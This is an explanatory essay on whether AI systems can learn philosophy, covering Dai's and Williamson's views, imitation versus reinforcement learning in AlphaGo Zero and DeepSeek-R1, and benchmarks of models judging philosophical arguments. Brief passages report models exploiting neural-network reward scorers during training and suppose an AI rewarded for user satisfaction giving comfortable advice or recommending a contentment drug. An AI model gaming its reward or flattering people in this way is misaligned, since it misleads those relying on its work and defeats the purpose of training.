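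The lack of a formal theory of philosophical reasoning does not show that philosophy needs a different ability. Euclid proved theorems more than two thousand years before anyone had modern formal logic, and Newton did physics without Solomonoff induction, a formal theory of inductive reasoning. People can evidently have an ability long before they have a theory of it. Language models likewise write good jokes and idiomatic French, although their developers had no formal theory of humour or complete grammar of French to give them.

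The comparison is also unfair to philosophy in one respect, because philosophers helped produce the formal theories of the other fields. Logic was a branch of philosophy for most of its history. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai recalls being drawn to probability theory because, together with the prior used in Solomonoff induction, it seemed an elegant solution to the philosophy of science. When philosophers find a formal theory, other people tend to count it as mathematics or science. Some philosophers have also tried to formalise parts of philosophy itself. Another commenter on the April 2026 post mentioned Edward Zalta, who aims to formalise ontology, the study of what exists.

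Formal logic has nevertheless helped AI in a way that has no counterpart in philosophy. It lets a computer check a proof, and developers can use the result as a reward. Solomonoff induction does not help in this way because no computer can carry it out exactly. Scientists discover their mistakes through experiments. Dai's argument is therefore stronger if it is about feedback. Philosophy could do without a formal theory if it had another dependable way to expose mistakes, but for many questions it has neither.

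Dai had raised another difficulty in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), which describes a kind of mind that would be highly intelligent but unable to do philosophy. Like AIXI, the mind forms its expectations by Solomonoff induction, and Dai argued that it could never realise its starting assumptions were wrong.

To see why, suppose the mind in Dai's example finds a box that correctly answers whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs. After watching the box succeed for a thousand years, a human scientist might suspect that it was doing something no computer could. The mind cannot suspect this, because it considers only worlds that a program could produce. It would keep explaining the box's answers with longer and longer programs, each with the answers so far built in.

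This is a serious problem for the view that every kind of intelligence brings philosophical ability with it, but less of a problem for Williamson. The human scientist in the example questions a basic assumption because of evidence, as real scientists sometimes do. The ideal mind lacks this ability, which science also needs, so it is bad at both philosophy and the most radical kind of science.

Dai left open how typical such minds are. Dai considered that philosophical ability might be almost universal among possible minds, with these a rare exception, or that humans might have gained it as a side effect of evolution's selection for something else. Unlike Dai's example, present-day language models do not run on one fixed rule of this kind, and they can at least discuss whether their assumptions are wrong. This does not show that they would identify a wrong assumption without a prompt.

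### Rules of thumb and feedback

A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* traced philosophy to rules of thumb from fields with feedback. This view is compatible with much of Williamson's, and it could also explain why philosophy might go badly. On this view, some of the rules still work on abstract questions but more of them fail, and good philosophers have a good stock of rules from other fields, good instincts about when to use them, and some luck.

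Besides the Dutch book, the commenter gave the example of Socrates, who reasoned about virtue by comparing it with strength and health. To see how a Dutch book works, suppose someone is 60% sure it will rain tomorrow and 60% sure it will not. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. They will then have spent $1.20 and will get back one dollar whatever the weather. Philosophers use this result to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, which require the two figures to add to 100%.

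The idea works well for rain but is less helpful in the Sleeping Beauty problem, a standard puzzle about probability and memory. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and make her forget the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers say one half, and others say one third.

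Betting can support either answer, depending on how many tickets count. Suppose that every time Beauty wakes, she can buy a ticket for *p* dollars that pays one dollar if the coin landed heads. If it landed heads, she gains 1 − *p*. If it landed tails, she wakes twice, buys two losing tickets and loses 2*p*. She breaks even on average when 1 − *p* = 2*p*, so a fair price is one third of a dollar. But if the researchers count only one ticket per experiment, she loses just *p* on tails, and the fair price is half a dollar. Ordinary betting doesn't show which rule is right, because people don't usually forget having placed a bet.

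Williamson's account of thought experiments has a similar weak point. In *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, Williamson (2024) discusses the rule of thumb behind our everyday judgments about what would happen if something else did, the "suppositional heuristic". To judge an "if" statement, a person supposes that the first part is true and then judges the second part on that basis. This is reliable for everyday objects such as rocks and bushes. But most people would call the statement "If 7 were even, it would not be divisible by 2" false. According to the standard theory of such statements, which Williamson defends, it is trivially true because 7 could not have been even. He attributes the contrary impression to the rule of thumb. Philosophers who think the ordinary judgment is correct would reject the theory instead, and no experiment can settle the matter.

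Dai objected to the commenter's theory based on personal experience. In college, Dai became interested in probability and in how to reason about one's own place in the universe. This led to decision theory and eventually to updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it received any evidence. Dai could not identify any rules from fields with feedback that had guided this work. The closest was a general wish to apply computer science to philosophical problems, which would not help anyone build an AI that reasons well.

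The reply only partly succeeds. Computer science gives plenty of feedback, since a faulty program often crashes. Someone who has spent years with programs might naturally think of an agent as a program that gives the same output wherever it runs, which helps in Newcomb's problem. People are also not very good at saying where their ideas come from. But Dai is right that the theory leaves out most of what one would want to know, including how a philosopher chooses the next step and how anyone develops good instincts about when a rule applies.

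In the same discussion, the AI researcher Connor Leahy took the argument about feedback further. Leahy thinks humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and expected to learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking hard alone. When Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, Leahy answered that acting in the world had cleared up confusions about practical decisions and even about Leahy's own values. That is believable, but it is harder to see how running a company would help with more abstract questions such as the Sleeping Beauty problem.

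If the commenter's theory is right, the first step of the either-or argument is true but implies less than it appears to. An AI would do philosophy with the same abilities it uses elsewhere, and it could learn useful rules from many more fields than any person could. But it would share human philosophers' weakness on questions far from any feedback, so copying those philosophers would not obviously help.

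### Two other views of philosophy

Williamson and Dai both expect philosophers to find answers to philosophical questions. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that philosophers should instead clear up the confusions that language creates. A simple example is the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there. It makes sound waves but causes no experience of sound, and once someone separates these two meanings, little is left to argue about.

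If philosophy is clarification, general ability may be nearly all an AI needs to do it. People already use language models to find ambiguities and make writing clearer, and developers have commercial reasons to keep improving these skills. People can also give some feedback by saying whether they still feel confused, though a fluent answer might make them feel less confused without making anything clearer.

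A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* who was sympathetic to Wittgenstein expected to be satisfied with an AI's philosophy if AI safety researchers had worked out how to make AIs do what people intend and had labelled its training examples. These researchers mostly share the commenter's preference for clear questions over obscure notions such as "objective reasons". But this is a case for learning from people, since other labellers might teach the AI to do philosophy in a way the commenter would dislike.

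Williamson thinks that views like Wittgenstein's have failed. In The Philosopher, he argues that philosophers of justice propose theories of what justice really is, and that no definition can make those theories true or false. Clarifying what words mean does seem to leave some disputes unsettled. Two people can agree on the meaning of every word in a debate about medical experiments on pigs and still disagree about whether to allow the experiments.

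Another commenter on the 2023 post suggested that philosophy consists of all the fields in which people do not agree on clear criteria of success, and that people stop calling a field philosophy once they do agree. This fits the history in The Philosopher's *philosophy as conceptual engineering*, in which physics, chemistry and biology separated from "natural philosophy" as their goals, methods and standards became explicit. Dai starts from a similar idea in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, that philosophy is what people do with questions for which they have no established method.

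On this view, philosophy has no special method that an AI could fail to learn. The commenter thought that philosophical questions might have little in common, and that it was partly a coincidence which ones lacked criteria at a given time. An AI might therefore do well on some and badly on others. The commenter's informal standard was that a good answer should seem intuitive, consistent and simple after enough reflection, and they sketched how to build each of these into a mathematical theory of agents. Another participant replied that differing intuitions are one reason philosophers do not converge.

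The definition would also make an AI's progress in philosophy hard to see. If an AI found a reliable test for consciousness and everyone came to accept it, consciousness would become a subject for scientists, as the motion of the planets did. The only questions still counted as philosophy would be those on which people could not yet agree whether the AI had succeeded.

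## What an AI can and cannot gain by copying human philosophers

Philosophy has no established method that developers could program into an AI, so they might instead train it on what philosophers have written. Whether that would be needless, futile or useful depends partly on how much of their reasoning philosophers put in writing.

### Proposing, judging and the hidden state

Dai's model in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* helps explain why a machine might fail to learn philosophy from examples. Its three parts are proposing arguments, judging them, and updating the hidden state that affects how a philosopher does both.

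Suppose a student reads Gettier's paper. From then on, when someone offers her a definition, she looks for cases in which a person is right only by luck, and she is less impressed by definitions that fit every ordinary case. Her next paper may contain a clever counterexample, but it will not show the new habits that led her to it.

Dai was tempted to think that a model could learn to judge philosophical arguments fairly easily. The essay does not give a reason, but philosophers leave more evidence of how they judge arguments than of how they invent them. A famous argument attracts hundreds of published replies, and developers can pay philosophers to rate more arguments.

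Dai thought it would be very hard or impossible for a model to learn which ideas a good philosopher comes up with when facing a new problem, because good examples of this are rare, even though libraries are full of philosophy. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai adds that much of what people label "philosophy" is unhelpful, and that nobody can quickly produce more of the good kind. A developer who needs more pictures of hands can photograph some, but has no similar way to get many more objections as good as Gettier's.

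The shortage matters less if good ideas follow patterns. One commenter on Dai's 2019 essay hoped that philosophers who solved many problems would discover "generators", ways of producing solutions that also work in other areas. A simple candidate is to take two things that usually go together and imagine a case that separates them. Gettier did this with knowledge and justified true belief, and trolley cases do it with how many people die and how they die. A model might learn this pattern from a few dozen examples, although it would still have to work out which two things were worth separating.

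Dai doubts that a model could learn C, because nobody can observe the hidden state. More papers would not solve this problem if they all left out the same thing.

The models in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment seemed better at A than at B, so B may be harder than Dai supposed. But finding an exception to a simple definition of "friend" takes only modest invention, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether models can learn to produce the rare ideas Dai had in mind.

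### A machine that never announces its final answer

Dai's comparison of philosophy with a computer that can revise its answers is also relevant to imitation. The idea of such a machine comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. For example, the machine might be used to work out whether a program will ever stop. It first displays "no" and runs the program. If the program stops, the machine changes its answer to "yes". Its last answer is always right, but someone who still sees "no" after a billion steps cannot tell whether that answer is final.

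Suppose developers train a copy on everything the machine displayed during its first billion steps. For any program that stops after that, the record contains only "no", so the copy learns to answer "no", which matches the record but is wrong. The record also leaves out the inner workings that would have led the machine to change its answer.

Human philosophy may be at a similar stage. If philosophers would eventually give up a view that nearly all of them now hold, an AI that copies them could fit everything they have written so far and still keep the view forever. Dai argued that nobody could know that a copy would reach the same answers as philosophers without understanding much better how they reason. This is a reason to worry only if philosophers are heading towards the truth, because a faithful copy would also make any mistake they are heading towards.

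A commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and testing them on human reasoning left out of their training. The developers would also compare the models with one another, and would become more confident if, as the models improved, each still rated the others' answers as acceptable and not disastrous. Dai replied that the models could all fail on a class of problems nobody had thought to test. In 1900, for instance, hardly anyone would have thought to ask whether a digital copy of a person is the same person.

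Dai's reply shows that such tests cannot make people certain, but nobody has tested human philosophers on undiscovered problems either. Developers could also imitate the situation Dai describes by removing Newcomb's problem and everything written about it from a model's training text, and then seeing how the model responds to the problem. A series of such tests would give some idea of how often models fail on kinds of problems new to them.

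### Reasoning that models write out

Language models now often write out long reasoning before they answer, which Dai's essay did not consider. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) examined the written reasoning of the language model DeepSeek-R1. The model often reconsidered what it had written, using words such as "wait" and "alternatively". A reader can follow it as it proposes an idea, finds a fault and tries something else.

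This makes part of C easier to study in a model than in a person. A model's connections normally stay fixed during a conversation, so an earlier argument can affect a later one only through the text the model is processing. Researchers can delete the argument, run the model again and see what changes, but they cannot make a philosopher forget an argument. However, the model's written reasoning may leave out much of what led to its answer, and the changes training makes to its connections are as hard to interpret as a philosopher's habits.

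A model's written reasoning also does not reveal what the people it learned from were thinking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an account by DeepSeek's researchers of how they built the model, describes this difficulty in a field far from philosophy. It explains that human answers often leave out the steps in which people reflect and check their work, and argues that training on such answers can therefore stop a model from finding good ways to reason. The researchers instead let the model develop its own habits by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers.

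Dai's point about C therefore seems right about what a model can gain by copying, but not about what it can learn in other ways. A model can acquire the habit of reconsidering even if its human examples rarely show it, as long as the model is rewarded for doing so.

### A model trained on Daniel Dennett

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) tested how closely a much older language model could copy one philosopher. They gave GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, extra training on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting four of the model's answers to each without picking out the best. Participants tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

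Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers expected experts on Dennett's work to be right 80% of the time, but the 25 who took part managed only 51%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, at 48%, and participants without a philosophical background did little better than chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

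These results are dated, because current models are far more capable than GPT-3. They show that even a weak model could write short passages that specialists often mistook for Dennett's, but not that it could reason as he did. Dennett had published on such subjects for decades, so the model could often give a plausible answer by recombining things he had already said. Nobody asked it to defend its answers against a new objection or to find a mistake in one of Dennett's books.

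The researchers point out that the experiment was not a Turing test, in which a judge questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. They also did not think the model held any philosophical views. Resemblance to a philosopher is a poor measure of philosophical quality. If the model had given a better answer than Dennett's, but the experts had noticed that it didn't sound like him, the answer would have counted against the model.

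The result fits the either-or argument's claim that a weak system can copy only the surface of philosophy, but is not strong evidence for that claim. To test it, the researchers would have had to compare how well GPT-3 reasoned before and after the extra training.

An AI that copies a group's views may also lag behind when those views change. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) considers language models that impersonate a group, such as physicists, on philosophical questions. The models' answers mostly reflect the range of views in their training text, which may predate a shift in the group's opinion. Letting a model look up recent writing, or training it further, can shorten the delay, but its answers can reflect a change only after people have written about it.

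Developers who want to copy philosophers also have to decide which ones. A commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* suggested Derek Parfit, David Lewis and Shelly Kagan's lectures on death. All three philosophers belong to the analytic tradition, which emphasizes explicit argument. Another commenter imagined a model that wrote everything like the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. Analytic philosophers would call its work bad philosophy, and Derrida's admirers would say the same of a model trained on Lewis. Dai hoped that a better understanding of what both traditions are doing would help people decide how to handle this disagreement. Dai supposed that developers would otherwise filter the training data by their own taste.

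### How a copy can beat its sources

An AI that copies many people can do better than the best of them, because combining their judgments can remove some of their mistakes. Suppose five judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is 17%, that exactly four are right is 36%, and that exactly three are right is 31%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time.

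If the judges always make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many judges there are. Real groups usually fall between this case and full independence. The last column of this table shows a hypothetical group in which every judge makes the same mistake on one question in five. On the other questions, each is independently right 87.5% of the time, so each judge's overall accuracy is still 70%.

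| Number of judges | Majority right if all errors are independent | Majority right if all judges are wrong together on one question in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

No number of judges can raise the last column above 80%, because voting does nothing about the mistakes they share.

A model can take a kind of majority vote among the people it copies. For example, a model that has learned to predict chess moves assigns a probability to each possible next move. With a setting called the temperature at 1, it plays a move with a probability of 30% about 30% of the time. With the temperature near zero, it almost always plays the most likely move. If many weak players would find the good move in some position, and the others would blunder in different ways, the good move is the most likely one.

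Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this on games from the chess website Lichess. They trained three models only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data presented each game as a string of text, without the rules or any labels showing which moves were good. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

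With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player they had learned from. For the first of these models, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This is what one would expect if weak players usually choose reasonable moves but occasionally make a serious blunder.

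The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers attribute this to less variety in the stronger players' moves, which left fewer individual errors to cancel out. They say a player rated 1000 may be like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 is not like a player rated 2000 with random mistakes added.

A model can also combine the strengths of different specialists. Suppose an exam is half logic and half ethics, with ten options for each question. A logician knows every answer in logic but guesses at random in ethics, and an ethicist does the reverse, so each scores 55% on average. On every question, a model that copies both equally gives the right option a probability of 55% and each wrong option 5%. If it always picks the most likely option, it answers every question correctly.

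Some of philosophers' errors, such as misreading an opponent or overlooking an ambiguity, would cancel out across many texts. A model that has read a hundred discussions of the same argument may well describe it more accurately than most of their authors. But philosophers also share errors. One commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* called the definition of knowledge as justified true belief a rare case of consensus in philosophy. If that is right, a majority vote among philosophers before Gettier would have supported that definition.

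Voting among familiar answers also cannot produce a new one. In chess, weak players often find the good move, so it is already in the data. Gettier's objection was valuable partly because so few people had thought of anything like it, and a system that favoured the most likely continuation would tend to miss such an idea. Zhang and colleagues similarly attribute their own result to removing errors, not to new abstract reasoning.

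These results suggest that imitation is sometimes both useful and necessary. An AI can gain from copying many people whose errors differ, even if it could never have invented their best ideas. It is likely to gain less from copying a small group of philosophers who agree with one another.

### Learning without human examples

Some AI systems have learned difficult tasks with little or no copying of people. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), the developers of the first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, gave it 100,000 games by top amateurs to copy and then had it improve by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and no human games, and began by placing stones at random.

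*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero improved. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, with a neural network suggesting moves and estimating who would win. The search usually found better moves than the network suggested on its own. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of the game, which made the next round of searching stronger. AlphaGo Zero later won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a world champion.

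AlphaGo Zero's score came from the rules of Go, which determine who has won, so it could play millions of games without a person judging any move. It rediscovered many standard human strategies and found new ones. AlphaGo Zero is the best example of the first half of the either-or argument, that a sufficiently capable system does not need human examples, but the result of a Go game is never in dispute.

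DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model DeepSeek made while developing R1, is closer to the case of philosophy because it is a language model. DeepSeek's researchers skipped the usual step of training the model on worked human answers before reinforcement learning. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and rewarded it for correct answers, which could be checked, and for laying out its reasoning and answer in the required format.

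For each problem, the model made 16 attempts. Training compared the score of each attempt with the average for the group:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose four of 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the other 12 are wrong and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the four right ones. If all 16 are wrong, they have the same score, so the model learns nothing from their correctness.

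During training, the model's single-attempt score on a 2024 American mathematics competition for strong secondary school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. The model also began to write longer reasoning, check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had trained it on examples chosen to show these habits. Later models have scored higher.

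R1-Zero had still learned from people, however. DeepSeek started from a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a great deal of mathematics and computer code. *DeepSeek-R1* says that this pretraining enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. This matters because a model that solves a problem on one attempt in six has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, while a model that solves it on one attempt in a million will almost never have a success to learn from.

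The experiment therefore supports the careful version of the either-or argument, which assumes ordinary pretraining, but not the claim that human examples are unnecessary in general.

DeepSeek's other results suggest that further imitation can be useful. For one version, the researchers used a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style. It scored 59.0% on the mathematics competition, lower than R1-Zero, but 71.7% on a test of following instructions, where R1-Zero scored 46.6%. The researchers blamed the lower mathematics score on the small number of examples. With more training of both kinds, the final R1 model reached 79.8% on the competition and 83.3% on the instructions test.

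Several smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning of larger ones became better reasoners than the ordinary versions of the same models. This is evidence against the claim that a less able system can copy only the surface of reasoning. But the smaller models were copying reasoning that included reflection and checking, which finished papers tend to leave out. Philosophers' drafts, abandoned arguments and recorded conversations might therefore be more useful for training than their published work, if developers could get enough of them.

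### Experience as a teacher, and what could score philosophy

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, want AI to depend much less on human examples. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but probably cannot take AI beyond people in many important fields. They say high-quality human data is running out and cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that *Learning from experience* (2026) links to this idea.

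One example is AlphaProof, a program that won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more, using proof-checking software to score its work.

Silver and Sutton want to extend this method to the real world using "grounded rewards", which are scores that come from the results of an action. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while an expert who reads the recipe and predicts that it will be good gives an ungrounded one. An AI rewarded only by the expert's opinion cannot discover a recipe that is better than the expert realises. An AI that learned philosophy only from human graders' verdicts, the most obvious substitute for a checkable reward, would be limited in the same way.

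Most philosophical questions have no test that shows whether an answer is right. Two copies of an AI could debate each other, much as AlphaGo Zero played against itself. The rules of Go determine who wins, but a debate about free will needs a judge, and a third copy of the same AI would probably share the debaters' mistakes. One commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested studying the positions that language models settle into when a debate goes on indefinitely, but added that these might be more like dogma.

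Another commenter pointed out that a step in a philosophical argument may look sound until someone thinks of an objection, and another objection may later refute that one. A judge can assess how well an argument withstands the objections raised so far, but not how well it would withstand objections nobody has raised.

Measuring results does not avoid the problem, because people have to decide which results count. A computer can simulate Newcomb's problem and count the money. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take only the closed box win $990,000 on average, and players who take both win $11,000. An AI that received the money as its reward would soon learn to take one box. Philosophers who favour taking both boxes already know these figures, but they reply that the predictor has filled the boxes before the player chooses, so taking both always wins $1,000 more than taking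 only the closed box would have. The simulation would train the AI to give one answer without showing that it was correct.

Ethics has the same difficulty. Suppose developers reward an AI for how satisfied people say they are after following its moral advice. It might learn to give comfortable advice, or to recommend a drug that makes everyone content. Anyone who objects to the drug thinks that other things matter besides satisfaction, and the AI was supposed to work out what they are as part of its task.

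Software can check arguments written in formal logic, and these checks would provide a useful reward for careful reasoning. But utilitarianism and many of its rivals can all be consistent, so an AI could not learn which to accept from a reward for consistency.

When developers replace checkable rewards with a weaker substitute, models can learn to exploit it. DeepSeek's researchers found that models did this during long training when a neural network scored their answers, so they did not use one to score reasoning problems. They trained R1-Zero on checkable rewards for 10,400 steps. When they later used rewards based on human preferences to improve R1's general answers, they did so only for the last 400 steps. They say finding reliable rewards for tasks such as writing remains an open problem.

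Silver and Sutton warn that without feedback from the world, an AI will become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge. They suggest that an AI that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event in terms of spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond these ways of thinking by making hypotheses and testing them.

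That account explains progress in physics well but is less convincing for philosophy. Gettier changed philosophers' minds about knowledge without an experiment, using two short stories that readers could judge for themselves. An AI could in principle correct the people it learned from in the same way. It would need to be good at finding such cases and at telling real counterexamples from false ones. It would have to learn those skills by imitation, from human graders, or through practice in fields where a computer can check the answers.

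## What tests show about language models' philosophical ability

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model not yet available to the public. Weinberg reported in *Those OpenAI Math Results* (2026), on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, that they contained 337 results on open problems and that the average result took about three hours of computing. OpenAI had already announced a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found the manuscripts so badly written that people needed AI to read them, but thought there was a lot to learn from them. Bad writing matters less in mathematics than in most fields, because proof-checking software can still establish whether a proof is correct.

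If philosophy depends on general capabilities, the progress behind these results should also have made AI better at philosophy. Researchers have looked for this improvement by measuring performance on smaller tasks, such as judging an objection or listing what matters in a moral dilemma. They can't count solved philosophical problems because philosophers would not agree on which ones an AI had solved.

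### Judging objections

Cooper and colleagues' dataset measures how well a model judges objections. It contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts that defend positions in fields such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and politics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Human raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the rater judges |
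|---|---|
| Centrality | How central the attacked issues are to the position |
| Strength | How successfully the critique attacks them |
| Correctness | How far the critique's claims are true |
| Clarity | How unambiguous it is after careful reading |
| Dead weight | How much of it has nothing to do with criticising the position |
| Single issue | How far it keeps to one issue |
| Overall | How good it is as a whole |

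One of the texts is about the gap between "is" and "ought". Many philosophers think that facts about how things are never imply, by themselves, what anyone ought to do. The text offers this counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The objection fails because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so even someone who thinks that nobody ever ought to do anything could accept it. A better critique objects to the second premise, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, because it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The raters gave this critique between 0.95 and 1.

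Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9 and called it devastating. The model correctly stated that the first premise describes a belief, but then wrote that the premise smuggles in moral content, which it called a well-known fallacy. It may have matched the argument to a familiar kind of mistake without checking whether the argument made that mistake. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict without much thought. Putting worked examples in the prompt prevented some of these failures, but not all.

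The researchers compared models by how they ranked pairs of critiques of the same text. Suppose a human rater gave two critiques 0.9 and 0.2. A model that ranks them in the same order has an error of 0, one that reverses them has an error of 0.7, and one that rates them equally has an error of 0.35. A model's final score is its average error over 255 texts. Random guessing gets about half of the comparisons wrong and scores 0.173, so comparing a model's score with 0.173 shows roughly what share of comparisons it got wrong, with clear-cut pairs counting for more than close ones.

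| Judge | Ranking error | Approximate share of comparisons wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 23% |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 | 46% |
| Random guessing | 0.173 | 50% |

Within each company, newer and larger models usually did better. Cooper and colleagues had not taken this for granted, because companies train models to please users, which could make them worse judges, and safety training could make them less willing to question accepted ideas. Scores rose gradually, from small models that did no better than guessing up to GPT-5. These results support the view that philosophical ability grows with general ability, apparently without a sharp threshold.

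However, a low error means only that a model judges critiques much as Emery Cooper does, because the ranking compares the models with her. She supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings. Other people came closer to her judgments than any model did. On 209 critiques that both she and Caspar Oesterheld rated, his ratings differed from hers by 0.139 on a measure that combines the dimensions, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5.

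The researchers also had four to six people rate a sample of 52 critiques and then discuss their disagreements for seven or eight hours. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters came to agree closely on a critique's strength but still disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. These results suggest the ratings reflect more than one person's taste, though raters who work together may share standards that other philosophers would reject.

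Style is a more awkward problem, because a model could do fairly well by recognising who wrote a critique, without understanding the argument. The long critiques the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong, and the critiques by models are disproportionately weak. More capable models may also be better at recognising the writer.

### Whether practice on checkable problems carries over

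Developers mainly use mathematics and programming problems to train models in "thinking", the long reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If the skill is general, thinking should also help a model judge philosophical arguments.

Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without thinking and found that thinking barely reduced the error. The error fell in six pairs, rose in three and stayed the same in one. For Claude Opus 4.1 it fell from 0.090 to 0.086, but for Claude Sonnet 4 it rose from 0.098 to 0.112. No change was larger than 0.015, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements. The researchers' best guess is that training on problems with easily checked answers does not generalise to conceptual questions.

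If they are right, AI could keep proving theorems without becoming much better at philosophy. But the comparison may not show this. In several of the pairs, both versions were the same model with the same training, and the researchers simply turned thinking on or off. If practice on mathematics had made that model a better judge of arguments, both versions would have benefited and the difference between them would still have been small. These pairs show that writing out more reasoning did little for the task, but not whether the earlier training helped.

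The ranking itself suggests the opposite. The top two models, GPT-5 and o3-pro, did much better than GPT-4.1. OpenAI made all three but trained only the top two to reason at length. The models also differ in many other ways, so this is not strong evidence either. A better controlled test would be to train a copy of one model further, only on mathematics and programming, and compare how well the copy and the original judge the same critiques.

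All these models date from 2025, and the results say little about how much carries over in the far stronger models of late 2026.

### Recognising a philosophy and applying it

Some tests avoid the lack of agreed answers by asking about philosophical views rather than which view is right. In 2024, several of the same researchers published a dataset of questions on Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is linked to someone else's prediction of it or to the choice of a similar agent. Some questions had an uncontroversial answer, such as what a given theory recommends. Others asked for the model's own view on questions that decision theorists dispute. More capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory, which recommends taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Someone who accepts that theory might see this as progress, but it could also mean that the more capable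 models had learned more from online discussions in which the theory is popular.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) tested much newer models on 220 opinions by US Supreme Court justices. For each opinion, three people with legal training answered fourteen questions about the justice's philosophy of law. One question was whether the opinion leaned towards natural law, which ties law to morality, or legal positivism, which holds that a rule can be valid law whether or not it is just. The annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time, and the leading models agreed with them nearly as often.

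The researchers then asked ten models to predict rulings. Each model received the facts of a case, the legal question and a profile of a judge's philosophy based on earlier opinions, but not the judge's name. Every case had a majority opinion and a dissent that gave opposite answers, so a model without the profile would be right exactly half the time. With the profile, the models were right 62% of the time on average, and the best, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, 71%.

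With a profile, the models predicted 83% of the majority opinions correctly but only 41% of the dissents. Without one, they sided with the majority 91% of the time, perhaps because they remembered the decisions or found the winning side more convincing. They could recognise a philosophy of law nearly as consistently as trained people, but they often failed to follow it to a conclusion that the Court had rejected.

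More capable models generally scored higher than less capable ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5 scored 65% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53%, while Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 67% and its Flash version 57%. Zheng and colleagues tested only understanding and prediction, so a high score would not show that a model could tell which philosophy of law is better.

### Listing moral considerations

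MoReBench, which Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests moral reasoning with 1,000 dilemmas. Professional philosophers wrote a rubric for each dilemma, with roughly 10 to 30 criteria for a good analysis, and a language model checks which criteria an answer meets. Leading models met about 60% to 75% of the criteria, which seemed low for systems that write fluently about ethics.

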